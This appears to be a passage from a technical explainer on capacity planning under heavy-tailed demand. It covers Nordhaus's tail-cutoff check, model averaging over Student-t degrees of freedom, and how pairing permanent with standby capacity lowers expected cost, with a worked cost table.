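Nordhaus describes a simple check for whether the tail drives a decision, using building rules near an earthquake fault. The analyst finds the best building distance from the fault when ignoring earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. The remote tail matters little if the best distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the answer depends on events for which the data provide no information.

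A planner can do the same with named scenarios, such as a heatwave during a major broadcast, and ask how often each would have to occur to justify more capacity. With a cost ratio of 99, a permanent unit pays for itself only if demand exceeds it for more than 88 hours a year. Suppose the scenario brings demand of 1,600 units for 40 hours once a decade, or four hours a year on average. Permanent capacity to meet it pays for itself only if a missing unit costs at least about 2,200 times as much as an idle one. Experts may find it easier to judge whether a scenario is that frequent, or a shortage that costly, than to choose ν.

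### Averaging over ν

If several values of ν fit about equally well, the planner can average their forecast probabilities instead of choosing one value. In the hundred-error record, values from 3 to 6 were all acceptable. Weighting these four fits by their likelihoods gives 42% to ν = 4, 26% to ν = 5, 22% to ν = 3 and 10% to ν = 6. At 50 units of demand per unit of error, the 99.9% capacity is about 1,400 units for the averaged forecast, compared with 1,290 to 1,543 for the separate fits.

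Further into the tail, the averaged forecast follows its heaviest-tailed member more closely, so the lowest ν the planner allows matters more. Averaging also cannot fix a family that fits badly. The averaged plan is still below the three errors in the record that are equivalent to 1,500 units.

### Standby capacity

Standby capacity, such as a contract for emergency power or rented servers, is cheap to hold but expensive to use. It suits rare peaks because the planner pays most of the price only if a peak occurs. *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993) extends Scarf's rule to a buyer with a second chance to purchase. The example below instead uses full distributions, to compare the Gaussian with the Student-t.

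Suppose permanent capacity costs 1 per unit per hour, used or not. Standby capacity costs 0.05 per hour to hold and another 10 for each hour of use, and a missing unit costs 100. Replacing the last permanent unit with a standby one saves 0.95 per hour but costs 10 whenever demand reaches it. Permanent capacity should therefore stop where

P(D > permanent capacity) = 0.95/10 = 9.5%.

One more standby unit costs 0.05 to hold and saves 100 − 10 = 90 whenever it prevents a shortage, so total capacity should stop where

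P(D > total capacity) = 0.05/90 = 0.056%.

The planner thus builds permanent capacity at the 90.5% level and total capacity at the 99.944% level, so shortages occur in about five hours a year instead of 88. The table shows the hourly cost minus 1,000, which is the hourly cost of serving a constant demand of 1,000 units.

| Plan | Permanent | Standby | Cost if demand is Gaussian | Cost if demand is Student-t, ν = 4 |
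|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent only, Gaussian forecast | 1,233 units | 0 | 267 | 377 |
| Permanent only, Student-t forecast | 1,265 units | 0 | 277 | 369 |
| With standby, Gaussian forecast | 1,131 units | 195 units | 187 | 245 |
| With standby, Student-t forecast | 1,111 units | 481 units | 202 | 211 |

At these prices, a plan that includes standby capacity costs less, even if it uses the wrong distribution family, than a permanent-only plan that uses the right one. The Student-t planner builds less permanent capacity than the Gaussian planner but more than twice as much standby. Wrongly choosing the heavier-tailed Student-t now costs 15 per hour, compared with 34 for wrongly choosing the Gaussian.

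These savings require standby capacity that starts in time and does not fail during the event that causes the peak. If every firm in a region relies on the same emergency supplier, a heatwave may leave most of them without standby capacity.
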